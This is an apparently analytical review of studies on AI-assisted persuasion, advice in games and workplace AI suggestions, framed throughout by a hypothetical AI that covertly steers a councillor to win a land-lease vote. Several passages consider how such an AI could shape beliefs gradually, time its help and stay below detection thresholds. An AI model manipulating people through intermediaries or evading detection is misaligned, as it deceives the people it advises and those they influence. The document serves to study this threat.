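Corti suggests using speech shadowing to study whether people who say things they don't believe come to believe them. Experiments with writing assistants have tested a similar question in text. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had configured to argue that it is good, others wrote with one configured to argue that it is bad, and a control group wrote without suggestions. The writers then answered a survey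 about their own views, and 500 independent judges rated the opinions in the posts.

The assistant's slant affected both the posts and the writers' survey answers. The survey came soon after the writing, so the result doesn't show how long the change lasts.

Longer suggestions seem to have more influence. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier research in which AI suggestions influenced writers' opinions, especially when the suggestions were whole paragraphs. It also notes that some attitudes are much harder to change than others. Implicit biases, for example, tend to change only briefly, while weaker beliefs respond more to new evidence. A councillor's opinion of one land deal is probably easier to change than her general distrust of developers.

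*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this can happen to people who feel in control. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. They then rewrote the suggestions in their own tone and added their own experiences and reasons, which made the assistant's framing part of their own argument. The researchers say their evidence is not strictly causal. Still, their account fits the trusted-adviser story, in which the AI influences the councillor largely by choosing what he sees. He could reject half of the AI's suggestions and still never consider an argument it left out.

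The final text can also misrepresent the councillor even if she approves it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) compared readers' impressions of writers from their own words with impressions of the same writers from AI-assisted text they had edited and approved. It reports that the assistance distorted readers' impressions of both the writers and their opinions. A colleague who reads the councillor's AI-assisted email might therefore misjudge how strongly she supports the lease until he talks to her.

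A speaker may pick up some of an AI's wording without having it dictated to her. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common in spontaneous speech. This is a change in vocabulary, not belief, but it could make it a little harder for listeners to tell her own sentences from the AI's.

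Repeating an AI's words from an earpiece may affect the councillor's beliefs less than editing its draft does. Corti explains the ease of shadowing by citing evidence that people can repeat words through a mental process separate from the one that handles their meaning. If that is right, the councillor could recite a speech without considering whether she agrees with it, whereas editing a draft forces her to decide what to keep. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that people defend a false claim better when they believe it, so an AI with a weak case might do well to have the councillor work on its drafts for some weeks before it dictates to her.

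## Games that compare advising a player with moving for the player

The speakers in the echoborg experiments had agreed to say whatever they heard, but a councillor who takes advice from an AI can rewrite or ignore its suggestions. Games are convenient for measuring how much this freedom reduces the AI's effect on the result, because they have a score.

### Bargaining for chips

Zhu and colleagues compared an advisor, a coach and a delegate in a trading game for three players. Each player starts with ten chips in each of four colours. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has private values for the other three colours. The players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another. The other two decide privately whether to accept, and if both do, the software picks one of them at random to make the trade. After nine turns, the players keep the value they have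 gained.

Suppose Ana values a red chip at $0.80 and a blue one at $0.40, while Ben values red at $0.50 and blue at $0.70. If Ana trades Ben five blue chips for five red ones, she gains 5 × (0.80 − 0.40) = $2.00 and he gains 5 × (0.70 − 0.50) = $1.00. Economists call these gains surplus, which totals $3.00 here. If Ana cautiously offered three chips for three, the surplus would be only $1.80. A group therefore loses surplus when its members trade too little, even if every trade benefits both sides.

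The researchers scored each group by dividing its total surplus by the largest total its members could have reached if they had known one another's values. In an earlier study of the same game, 72 groups of people without AI averaged 0.537. The AI (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with special instructions) did slightly better, averaging 0.595 when it played all three seats in a simulation.

Each of the 81 groups in the new experiment played three games in random order, one with each kind of help. On each turn, players chose whether to use the AI, and they could not see whether another player's offer had come from it.

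| Help available | Players who liked it best | Group score relative to no AI | Offers made with the AI | Surplus per trade, AI offers | Surplus per trade, players' own offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44.0% | +0.006 | 54.9% | $3.20 | $2.68 |
| Coach | 15.2% | +0.026 | 43.4% | $2.90 | $2.75 |
| Delegate | 19.3% | +0.084 | 48.5% | $3.29 | $3.11 |

The remaining 21.4% of players wanted no AI. Players who chose the advisor often said it helped them while leaving them in control. Those who chose the delegate mostly liked having fewer decisions to make.

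Only the delegate seems to have raised group scores, and the evidence for that is fairly weak. If the delegate had no effect, a difference at least this large from the groups without AI would arise about 3% of the time (p = 0.033). But the researchers compared three kinds of help with those groups, which made it more likely that at least one would show a large difference by chance. Correcting for this raised the figure to 10%, above the usual 5% threshold. The groups without AI also came from the earlier study, so they may have differed in other ways.

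Comparing the delegate with the advisor avoids that second problem, because the same groups played with both. The difference is 0.078, with a standard error of about 0.03 judging by the spread of the groups' scores, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The delegate's estimated effect is still hard to believe. Players let it make fewer than half of their offers, yet the estimated gain was 0.084, compared with 0.058 when the AI made every decision for everyone. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.16, and the true effect is probably towards the lower end.

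### Access and use

These group scores measure the effect of having access to an AI, whether or not players used it. For individual players, access to the delegate raised the score by an estimated 0.028. Dividing that by the share of players who used it for an offer gives an estimated effect of about 0.043 among users. Neither estimate was statistically significant.

In the delegate games, players who never used the delegate for an offer averaged 0.218, compared with 0.201 for those who did and 0.179 for people in the groups without AI. The non-users may have benefited from good offers made by other players' delegates, or the better bargainers may have chosen to play for themselves. The researchers lean partly towards the second explanation, because non-users gained nothing in the advisor games, even though the AI's offers there led to about as many trades of about the same quality.

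Players who used the AI more often didn't score higher either. This comparison wasn't randomised, and people who found the game hard may have asked for more help, but it doesn't support the idea that more frequent assistance is better.

### What players did with good advice

Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's lead to what they call a human filter. With the advisor or coach, the player could change or discard the AI's offer.

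Players who asked the advisor for an offer sent it unchanged 70.6% of the time. When they edited it, they made the trade smaller 49.1% of the time and larger 37.1% of the time. For example, if Ana cut her offer from five chips to four, she would lose $0.40 and Ben $0.20. The coach had less influence than the advisor. Only 30.5% of players changed their offer after reading its comments. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, players kept their original decision 96% of the time, even when the coach recommended the opposite.

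However, editing can't explain most of the gap. The offers players made with the advisor's help created $3.20 of surplus per trade, almost as much as the delegate's $3.29, and players used the advisor for more of their offers. By a rough calculation from the table, the quality of the AI's offers accounts for about a sixth of the difference in surplus per trade. The rest comes from the offers players made by themselves, which were much better in the delegate games. Players may have copied the delegates' bolder trades, or the players who made their own offers may have been stronger.

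Advice may also have made players less willing to accept offers. Players using the advisor accepted 40.3% of the offers they received, while those not using it accepted 49.8%. The researchers suggest that a player who has seen the AI's reasoning applies stricter criteria. A refusal can benefit the player while reducing the group's total surplus, so that total is an imperfect measure of how well an AI serves the person it advises.

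Time pressure is another possible explanation. Players had 60 seconds per turn, and the model took about 10.6 seconds to respond. Players using the advisor or coach then had to read the response and decide what to do with it, while the delegate acted for them. With more time, players might have made better use of advice. The councillor would usually have hours to think about a draft email, but only seconds to think about a prompt during a meeting.

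Caution may also be more useful outside the game. People like one-for-one chip trades because they look fair, and the researchers note that such offers can build trust. But their players were strangers who had no later dealings in which goodwill could help them. If the councillor keeps a colleague friendly by softening a demand the AI suggested, she may lose something today and get it back at the next vote. An AI acting for her might not make that trade-off as well.

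### Advice in a game of alliances

Diplomacy is closer to the council because players have to persuade one another. It is a board game in which seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. They negotiate, write their moves in secret and then reveal them all at once. Players compete for supply centres, the spaces on the map that count as points. They need allies to capture many of these, but an ally can promise support and then attack.

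Meta's program Cicero, released in 2022, plays the whole game of Diplomacy, including the conversations. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) turned it into an adviser and tested it in a dozen games with 41 people, some of whom had never played before. On every turn, the software randomly gave each person suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. The table shows how many suggestions they accepted.

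| Players | Suggested moves accepted | Suggested messages accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Experienced players | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

Novices accepted moves about five times as often as experienced players did. Both groups ignored nearly all the messages.

These percentages are only a rough guide to the AI's influence. They can be too low because players often reworded a message but kept its meaning. For example, when the AI suggested asking an opponent "bounce in Galicia again?", the player sent a complete and slightly more polite question. The percentages can also be too high because players can agree with a suggestion without being influenced by it. At the start of a turn, novices' own plans already contained 80% of the individual moves the AI recommended. This overlap fell by 10% over the turn, while players were negotiating with one another.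 An AI that watched the councillor do what it recommended would also find it hard to tell whether its advice was the cause.

To estimate how much the advice helped, the researchers used a regression to predict how many supply centres a player gained or lost each turn. Receiving both kinds of advice was associated with the best results, and receiving only suggested moves with slightly positive ones. Turns with no advice had slightly negative results, with a coefficient of about −0.05 supply centres, and receiving only messages was also associated with worse results. In five games where novices received both kinds of advice, only one player was eliminated, although three or four usually are. In the other four, the novices finished with more supply centres than they had at the start.

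A dozen games are too few to measure effects this small reliably, and the harm from messages alone, in particular, may be due to chance. The design could also understate the benefit of advice, because a good move suggested on one turn may help the player on the next, when that player has no advice. The safest conclusion is that advice on moves helped beginners, who accepted much more of it.

One episode shows why a player might do better to ignore a suggested message. A person playing Italy had just captured Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it. Russia asked why Italy had attacked, and the AI suggested replies that feigned ignorance and shifted the blame. The player didn't send them, having realized that talking to Turkey mattered more. Turkey had a unit next to Warsaw, and the player persuaded it to help defend the city, which Italy kept.

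The advice also tended to suit Cicero's own way of playing. Cicero might advise a player to attack a neighbour the player wanted as an ally. Gu and colleagues think this happened because Cicero suggested the moves it would have chosen in that position. An AI with its own plans for the land lease could similarly give the councillor suggestions that made sense for the vote but not for the councillor's career.

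### Playing well and talking well

Players may have been right to be choosier about messages than about moves. Many of the same researchers had already studied how Cicero wins. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes 24 games in which Cicero played against two to four people at a time. Cicero won 20.

To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before anyone spoke, and took Cicero's plans from its records. They then used software to find messages that suggested a move. A suggestion counted as successful if the recipient hadn't planned the move but then made it. This is a stricter measure than an attitude scale because it records a change in what somebody did.

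People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts. Cicero was therefore about half as persuasive as its human opponents, even though it beat almost all of them. Only 81% of the cases that the detection software labelled as persuasion were correct, and it missed 28% of the real ones. These errors could produce a gap this large only if they were very different for people and for Cicero.

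Games between copies of Cicero are further evidence that its victories came from its moves. Over 180 games, the researchers varied the messages that some copies could send. The most useful kind of message added only 0.2 supply centres (interval −0.5 to 0.9) compared with random messages from old games, while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8.

Distrust may explain part of Cicero's poor record with people. The players knew that a bot was in the game, and most could identify it reasonably well by the end. They suspected 14.4% of its messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. Yet Cicero broke commitments to people about half as often as people broke commitments to each other (0.76% of messages versus 1.5%). Players might have been more willing to act on the same messages from a trusted human ally.

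Cicero is also an old system. The newer models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested were more persuasive than champion debaters, so suggested messages from a current model might deserve more attention than Cicero's did. But an AI that is excellent at arguing for the lease could still give the councillor poor advice about which colleague to approach or what to offer him. Their results don't show whether an AI can make these judgments, because they assigned each persuader a target.

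### One strong move at the right time

In chess, researchers can control how much help a player receives and when. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) set up games between two copies of the Stockfish engine, both weakened to a rating of 1500, just past the beginner stage. A full-strength copy watched each game and could replace a limited number of White's moves with its own. White scored 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Each average below comes from a million games, so chance errors are tiny.

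| Help given to White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| One strong move at a random time | 0.512 |
| Five strong moves at random times | 0.585 |
| One well-timed strong move | 0.705 |
| Two well-timed strong moves | 0.822 |

Five random move suggestions from an engine raised the score by 0.070. One well-timed suggestion from the same engine raised it by 0.190, more than two and a half times as much.

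A full-strength engine playing every move would beat a 1500-rated opponent almost every time, so help could add at most about 0.485. One well-timed move added 39% of that and two added 63%, many times their share of White's decisions. Five randomly timed moves added 14%, and they make up 12.5% of White's decisions if a game lasts about 40 moves a side. The benefit of randomly timed help was therefore roughly proportional to its share of decisions, as the simple model of the councillor's campaign assumes.

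A few decisions in a game matter far more than the rest, as with the timing of the council vote in that model. In many positions, a weak player finds a move nearly as good as the engine's, so replacing it changes little. There are a few positions where the obvious move loses a piece or misses a win, and the rest of the game depends on what the player does there. Someone who replaces moves at random will therefore mostly change ones that matter little.

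An adviser with one suggestion left has to compare what it would gain now with what it could expect to gain by waiting. Keren tested a simple rule that stepped in as soon as the strong move looked better than the weak one by a fixed margin. It scored 0.656 with one move. A rule that weighed the present opportunity against likely future ones reached the 0.705 in the table. A helper with limited hindsight, which could also try waiting for its next opportunity and keep the better result, scored 0.743, so even a very good timing rule misses some of the possible benefit.

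The better rule also scored a move by how the game would end if the weak player made all the remaining moves, while the simple rule scored only the immediate improvement in the position. An excellent move can be poor advice if it begins a plan the player can't finish. Similarly, a modest argument the councillor can defend may serve her better than a brilliant one she can't answer questions about.

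The chess helper intervened rarely but saw every move, so the 0.705 result is evidence about an adviser that follows everything and speaks occasionally. An AI that listens to all the councillor's meetings and speaks up once a month is in that position, and might choose its moment well. People might also call it occasional advice if the AI heard from her only on Sundays, but that AI will miss many of the important moments.

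People would benefit less than the weakened engine did, because they are worse at turning a good position into a win. In online games between people rated about 1500, players whose position was worth 0.75 at move 30 averaged 0.64, while the engine averaged 0.81 from equally good positions. Across all the positions compared, people scored about 0.08 lower than the engine, so Keren estimates that one well-timed move would give a person a score of about 0.63. This is a rough guess, since nobody gave moves to human players. It may be too high, because the gap was largest in the best positions, which are the ones good advice produces.

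### Detecting help from the quality of play

Advice that improves someone's decisions leaves traces in those decisions. Chess organisers look for these traces by comparing a player's moves with an engine's. The standard method checks whether the moves match more often than is normal for a player of that strength. In *Chess Signatures of Play*, Turk and Polson (2026) propose a test that also considers when the good moves occur. Most people play worse as positions get harder, so if a player's accuracy repeatedly rises straight after difficult positions, that is a reason to suspect help.

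One game provides too little evidence to show that a player cheated, so the test combines evidence across games. It keeps a score for each player that starts at 1. An ordinary game lowers the score a little, and a suspicious one can multiply it many times. The test flags the player when the score reaches 100. By a standard theorem, an honest player has at most a 1% chance of ever being flagged, however many games the organisers check, provided that the test is based on an accurate model of how that player normally plays.

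The researchers simulated 40-game matches in which the player made 40 moves per game, and they varied how many of those moves came from an engine.

| Assisted moves per game | Share of moves | Chance of detection over the match |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | Up to 12.5% | Almost none |
| 8 | 20% | 15% |
| 12 | 30% | 79% |
| 20 | 50% | 100% |

Help therefore became detectable when it covered somewhere between a fifth and a third of the moves. The simple model of the councillor's campaign instead assumed a fixed risk for each assisted act. If every assisted move carried the same independent risk, a 79% chance of detection at 12 assisted moves a game would imply about a 48% chance at five. In the simulation, the chance at five was close to zero, because normal variation in a player's results hid the effect of so few assisted moves.

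Together with the previous experiment, this suggests that help can change a result even when it is much too small to show in the quality of play. Turk and Polson describe this as a limit on every method that judges players by their moves. They warn that passing the test does not show that a player is innocent.

The exact percentages are less certain than they look in the table, because all the games were synthetic and the simulated cheaters behaved in the way the test was designed to detect. In another simulation, where players received a little help on every move, the new test performed poorly and a test based on totals caught them easily. The researchers recommend using both. So neither a fifth nor a third is a general threshold, even within chess.

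False accusations are the opposite risk. In 2023 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura scored 45.5 points out of 46 in online blitz games, and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik publicly suggested that this was too improbable to be honest. Chess.com, which hosted the games, had produced nearly 2,000 reports on his play and found no cheating. A separate analysis co-written by Polson put the probability that he was innocent at about 99.6%. A very strong player who plays thousands of games will have some remarkable streaks. When the researchers simulated honest players of about Nakamura's strength and style, their test flagged none of them in 400 attempts.

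The councillor's colleagues could make the same mistake, suspecting that an AI wrote an unusually good speech when she had simply prepared well. They would also have far less evidence than a chess organiser. The simulated test used 800 games to establish what honest play looks like and then needed a long match to reach a conclusion, while a council might hear her speak about the lease three or four times.

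### From the board to the council

These results are hard to apply to persuasion, mainly because the chess helper could tell which moves were good. Stockfish can estimate White's chances in any position, and the better timing rule was trained on 100,000 stored games. No program can measure a conversation about a land lease so precisely. An AI could try to predict which moment will matter to a colleague, but it would rarely find out whether it had been right, and it couldn't replay the meeting to see what would have happened otherwise. Its timing would probably be worse than the chess helper's, perhaps much worse.

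The effect of timing may also depend on where the AI's advantage comes from. In chess, one move can win the game. Hackenburg and colleagues link the AI's advantage in conversation to the number of facts it presents, and each fact adds only a little. If that is right, one brilliant sentence won't help the councillor much. Timing should matter more for the decisions around the conversation, such as whom to approach first and whether to call the vote before the summer recess, which are more like moves in Diplomacy.

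The other large difference is that the weakened engine had to play every move it received, whereas people turn down most advice. If a chess player accepted a single well-timed suggestion as often as the Diplomacy players accepted suggested moves, the average gain of 0.190 would shrink to about 0.06 for a novice and 0.01 for an experienced player, so an AI could time its advice perfectly and still achieve little. These figures mix two games and may be too pessimistic, because people might be more willing to take advice when they can see that they are in trouble, and the AI could try again later if they refuse.

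They also make it harder to choose an intermediary. An experienced councillor starts with more influence over her colleagues, but if she is like the experienced Diplomacy players, she will reject most of the AI's suggestions. A newcomer would follow more of its advice but have less standing with her colleagues. Neither chess nor the bargaining game includes that trade-off, because a strong move or a good offer has the same value whoever makes it.

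## Field studies of workers who receive AI suggestions

The Diplomacy games suggested that an AI choosing between an experienced councillor and a newcomer would help the newcomer more, but a board game has fixed rules and a limited set of moves. In studies of ordinary work, who gained most from AI suggestions varied by workplace. The weakest workers gained most in customer support, while the middling ones gained most in a study of sales agents. In Kenya, owners of struggling small businesses did worse with an AI adviser than without one.

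### Suggested replies in customer support

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 support agents who worked for a large American software company. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small-business owners in text chats that lasted about 40 minutes. During each chat, an assistant built on an OpenAI language model suggested replies that the agent could send, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained it on the company's past chats, labeling those from top agents. Most of the agents who received the assistant got it in late 2020 or early 2021, so the results reflect models far weaker than today's.

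With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more. The most skilled fifth resolved no more than before, and their success rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

The company didn't choose at random who got the assistant first, so the researchers compared the change in each agent's results with the change among agents who didn't have it yet. In a small randomised pilot, the 22 agents who received the assistant improved by a similar amount.

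The suggestions seem to have supplied knowledge that agents lacked. Chats became 15% shorter for the problems an agent had met least often and 10% shorter for the most familiar ones. The weaker agents changed their wording more than the best agents did, and the two groups' messages became more alike.

Agents followed 38% of the suggestions, counting cases where they typed something very similar, so some of those replies might have been the same without the AI. Agents with more than a year's experience followed 30% at first, compared with 37% for those with less than three months, but the difference disappeared within five months. This is some evidence that experienced intermediaries may become more willing to follow an AI's suggestions, although experienced Diplomacy players rejected nearly all of them. The most skilled agents also followed more suggestions over time, even though their work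 got slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that these agents settled for adequate suggestions instead of writing better replies themselves.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. It covered 5,940 customer service agents with less than a year in the job, who handled refunds, exchanges and late deliveries. For four weeks in early 2024, about half the agents, chosen at random, saw two AI-drafted lines at the start of a chat, one identifying the customer's problem and one proposing a solution. The researchers ranked the agents by their customer ratings over the four weeks before the experiment. The table shows how access to the AI changed results for each group in this ranking.

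| Agents, by earlier ratings | Time to identify the problem | Customer rating (1 to 5) | Dissatisfied customers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.6% | +0.81 | −21.5 |
| Second fifth | −11.0% | +0.19 | −5.1 |
| Middle fifth | −11.5% | +0.08 | −2.1 |
| Fourth fifth | −7.4% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Highest fifth | −4.0% | −0.28 | +7.0 |

These results are in the same direction as the earlier study's, but their size is hard to believe. The lowest fifth used the AI in 39% of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using it in every chat would have raised their ratings by 2.1 points on a five-point scale, a large effect for two lines of text. The five changes in rating also average about 0.16 (counting the fourth fifth as zero), nearly four times the effect of 0.042 that the researchers found for all agents together. This gap may arise because the groups had very different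 numbers of rated chats. Luck may also have affected the ranking. Some agents in the lowest fifth had probably had a bad month and would have improved anyway, and the comparison with agents who had no AI may not have fully corrected for this.

Ni and colleagues think good agents got worse because the AI disrupted their routine. These agents don't seem to have relied on it too much, since they used it in only 18% of their chats. Agents handled between two and three chats at once, and when the best ones used the AI, they spent longer in other chats before returning to the customer they had been helping. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, and the councillor would usually be talking to one colleague at a time, but live prompts could also divide her attention between her colleague and the AI.

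Customers liked the assisted chats better on average, but just as many came back within three days with the same problem. The AI had improved the conversation without changing what the agents were allowed to offer. An AI could also make the councillor more pleasant to deal with, but if a colleague opposes the lease because the price is too low, she may need to get a higher price to persuade him.

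### Coaching sales agents

Sales is closer to the councillor's task because the customer may not want what the agent is offering. *Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2021) reports three randomised experiments on software that trains sales agents by giving them feedback. The first experiment included 429 agents, according to an earlier summary by Luo, Qin and colleagues (2020). The work predates ChatGPT, so it is now useful mainly for what it shows about how people learn from an AI.

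The first experiment compared the AI coach with human managers. Middle-ranked agents gained most from having the AI instead, while the lowest- and highest-ranked agents gained little. The lowest-ranked had the most trouble with the amount of information the AI gave them, and the highest-ranked disliked having an AI coach more than the others did. Because these gains are relative to a manager's coaching, agents who gained little may still have benefited from the AI's.

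In the second experiment, the researchers restricted how much feedback the AI gave to low-ranked agents, and their performance improved significantly. In the third, the AI and human managers together did better than either alone. Managers could add the personal skills that the software lacked. If the same is true of politics, a newcomer to the council might get more from an AI's advice if an older colleague helped her interpret it, although that colleague might also ask where it came from.

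AI can also help a sales agent before the persuasion starts. *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (Jia, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports a telemarketing experiment with 40 agents and 3,144 customers. An AI handled the routine first part of the job, finding likely customers, and the agents did the rest. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) contrasts this arrangement with the support assistant. It argues that AI tends to even out differences in skill when it helps people moment to moment, and that how a firm builds AI into the work affects whether it replaces effort or amplifies skill. If an AI tells the councillor only which colleague is wavering, she still has to persuade him, and a skilled councillor can do more with that information.

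In some recent sales experiments, AI has served customers without a worker. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) covers field experiments of this kind in online retail. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, compared an AI sales agent with human chat staff on 20 websites between May and September 2026. Among visitors who started a chat, 11.26% of those who talked to the AI went on to buy, book or make a serious enquiry, compared with 11.20% of those who talked to a person. Tannenbaum's company makes the AI, and visitors decided whether to chat after seeing who was offering help, so the two groups may have differed. If the AI and the staff really did perform equally, the AI had no advantage that a worker using its suggestions could have kept. Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found that AI clearly beat professional canvassers. Shoppers who open a chat window are often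 already interested in buying, so a better persuader may make less difference to them.

### Open advice to business owners

The AI in the Kenyan study gave much broader advice. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 owners of small businesses such as farms, restaurants and internet cafés. They gave a random half access to a WhatsApp adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and the other half standard business guides. Owners could ask the AI about anything, and it usually answered with three to five suggestions. When one owner asked how his fast-food stand could compete with several others beside the same minibus terminus, the AI suggested unusual dishes, better service, a loyalty scheme, community events and a cleaner kitchen.

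The 2023 experiment measured success by owners' reported revenues and profits. The AI made no clear difference on average. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the AI made owners whose businesses had been doing poorly do nearly 10% worse, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. In the 2024 analysis, the evidence was stronger for the loss (p = 0.007) than for the gain (p = 0.07).

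The two groups had asked for much the same help. Low performers received 22 suggestions on average and high performers 26, on similar subjects. A program trained to predict an owner's group from their questions was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

Low and high performers used the advice differently. Among low performers without the AI, 39% mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business. The AI raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Such advice can be expensive to follow, even though it sounds sensible. If a meal costs 150 shillings to make and sells for 200, a 10% discount cuts the profit on each meal from 50 shillings to 30, so the owner has to sell two thirds more meals to make the same profit. High performers with the AI described more specific changes. One found other sources of power for blackouts, and another began renting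 out gaming accessories at an internet café.

Otis and colleagues conclude that the stronger owners were better at picking out the useful advice. They reached this explanation after seeing the results. In a February 2024 draft, they had instead blamed the losses on low performers asking for help with harder tasks. The later explanation fits the messages better, but others are possible. For example, a profitable business may have had the money to try a specific idea, while a struggling one could afford only to change its prices. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026) nevertheless state as fact in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* that weaker owners lacked the judgement to filter the advice.

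### Why skill helps in one case and not in another

A support agent who receives a suitable reply can send it with one click. The AI has done the difficult part, so a beginner gains a lot and an expert gains little. A business owner who receives five ideas has to choose one and then carry it out for weeks, which takes the skill that a weak owner lacks. The same difference could appear on the council. If a colleague emails a question about flood risk, a drafted answer would help a newcomer more than a veteran. But if the newcomer asks how to win the vote, the AI might suggest a petition, a letter to the newspaper and a private talk with the finance chair. The newcomer might start the petition without knowing, as a veteran would, that the chair hates being lobbied in public.

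This explanation fits the support studies well, except for the decline among the best agents. If the AI only supplied missing skill, experts would gain nothing, but they wouldn't get worse. The decline needs a second cause, such as distraction or the temptation to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one.

Support agents also had to choose among suggestions, and they ignored most of them. Their choice was easier, partly because they could usually see whether a reply answered the customer's question and then see the reaction. An owner who cuts prices has to wait for the month's revenue, which also depends on the weather and the competition. Jones and colleagues found that people learned to discount a bad adviser only when they saw the correct answers, and a struggling owner rarely gets such clear feedback.

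The sales experiments provide the most direct evidence that overload is part of the explanation, because Luo and colleagues changed the amount of feedback themselves and low-ranked agents improved. Overload could also have contributed to the losses in Kenya, where each question produced several suggestions. But low performers received no more suggestions than high performers did, so overload could explain their losses only if they were worse at handling the same number.

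The AIs also differed in their training and information. The support assistant was trained on thousands of chats about the same software, and it made no suggestion when it had too little relevant data. The Kenyan adviser was a general model with short instructions and no information about a business except what the owner typed, so its advice may simply have been worse. Researchers could separate the effect of advice quality from the effect of open-ended advice by giving everyone the same AI and randomly assigning some people finished drafts and others a list of options.

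Human help may make up for people's weak judgement. David Holtz, who co-wrote the Kenyan study, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence human coaches can do this, which agrees with the third sales experiment.

A newcomer can gain more from the AI than a veteran and still be less persuasive. At Alibaba, the AI narrowed the gap between weak and strong agents, but the order of the five groups stayed the same. In Kenya, the gap widened. If a newcomer and a veteran councillor were equally willing to cooperate, the veteran would be the better intermediary in either case. That might change if the AI could write nearly everything the newcomer sends.

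### When the adviser and the worker want the same thing

All these workers had good reason to want the AI to succeed. Managers at the software company estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40% of a support agent's pay, and the Kenyan owners kept any extra profit. Most of the support customers wanted the same outcome, since they had come to get a problem solved. The studies therefore measure how well an AI can pass skills to a willing person, but not whether it can get that person to pursue a goal they would reject if they understood it, or to manipulate somebody else.

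Support agents probably accepted suggestions more often than they would have from a manipulative AI, because the AI shared their goals. They had no reason to look for a hidden purpose in a suggested reply. If the councillor suspects that the AI cares more about the lease than about her, she may read its drafts more critically, even the good ones.

Workers can retain skills they learn from an AI's suggestions. The support assistant sometimes broke down for minutes or hours, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at how agents worked without it. After one month with the assistant, agents were hardly faster during a breakdown than before they first used it. After three months, they were clearly faster. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed its suggestions closely, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. Breakdowns were rare, so the estimates are rough, but they suggest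 that the intermediaries who follow an AI most closely may also learn the most from it. After a few months of good drafts, the councillor might be able to argue for or against the lease without the AI's help.

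## Whether targets and bystanders notice

A colleague who receives an AI-assisted email from the councillor might recognise that a machine wrote it, that someone is trying to change his vote, or that a figure in it is false. Because he has known her for years, he might also feel that she isn't behaving like herself. He might notice any of these without the others. For example, he could recognise a chatbot's style and assume she was only saving time, or believe she wrote every word and still see that she is trying to change his vote.

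Noticing doesn't always make people harder to influence. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, most people who had caught an AI assistant making four errors still took its advice when they were unsure of their own answer.

Lawmakers have focused on whether a message comes from a machine. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. This rule protects people from persuasion only if knowing that changes how they respond.

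### Knowing that a machine wrote it

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a label makes an AI-written argument less convincing. In 2024, the researchers had 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Everyone who got the same policy read the same text. The researchers randomly assigned people to be told that an expert AI model had generated the message, that a policy expert had written it, or nothing about its author.

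The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The increase with the AI label was 0.1 points larger than with no label (interval −1.7 to 2.0) and 1.0 point smaller than with the human label (interval from 2.9 points smaller to 0.8 points larger). Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so they hadn't overlooked it. The label may matter more for older people, whose support rose about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one.

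The comparison with the human expert matters most for the councillor, because sending the AI's text under her own name replaces a machine author with a human one. By this estimate, that would increase the text's effect by only about a tenth. However, the AI label described an expert model trained in US policy. Gallegos and colleagues accept that this claim of expertise may have influenced the result, so a label without it might have reduced the text's effect more.

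Several other studies did find a penalty. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they believed an AI had written them. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that labels made content seem less accurate but otherwise had limited effects. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that readers doubted labeled headlines even when the headlines were true or written by a human, because readers assumed the AI had done all the work.

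These studies mostly measured what people thought of the message, while Gallegos and colleagues also measured what they thought of the policy. People can think less of a message without being less persuaded by it. In another experiment in the 2024 survey, people who learned that advice came from an AI rated its source as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. Similarly, a colleague might think less of the councillor's email but come to support the lease just as much.

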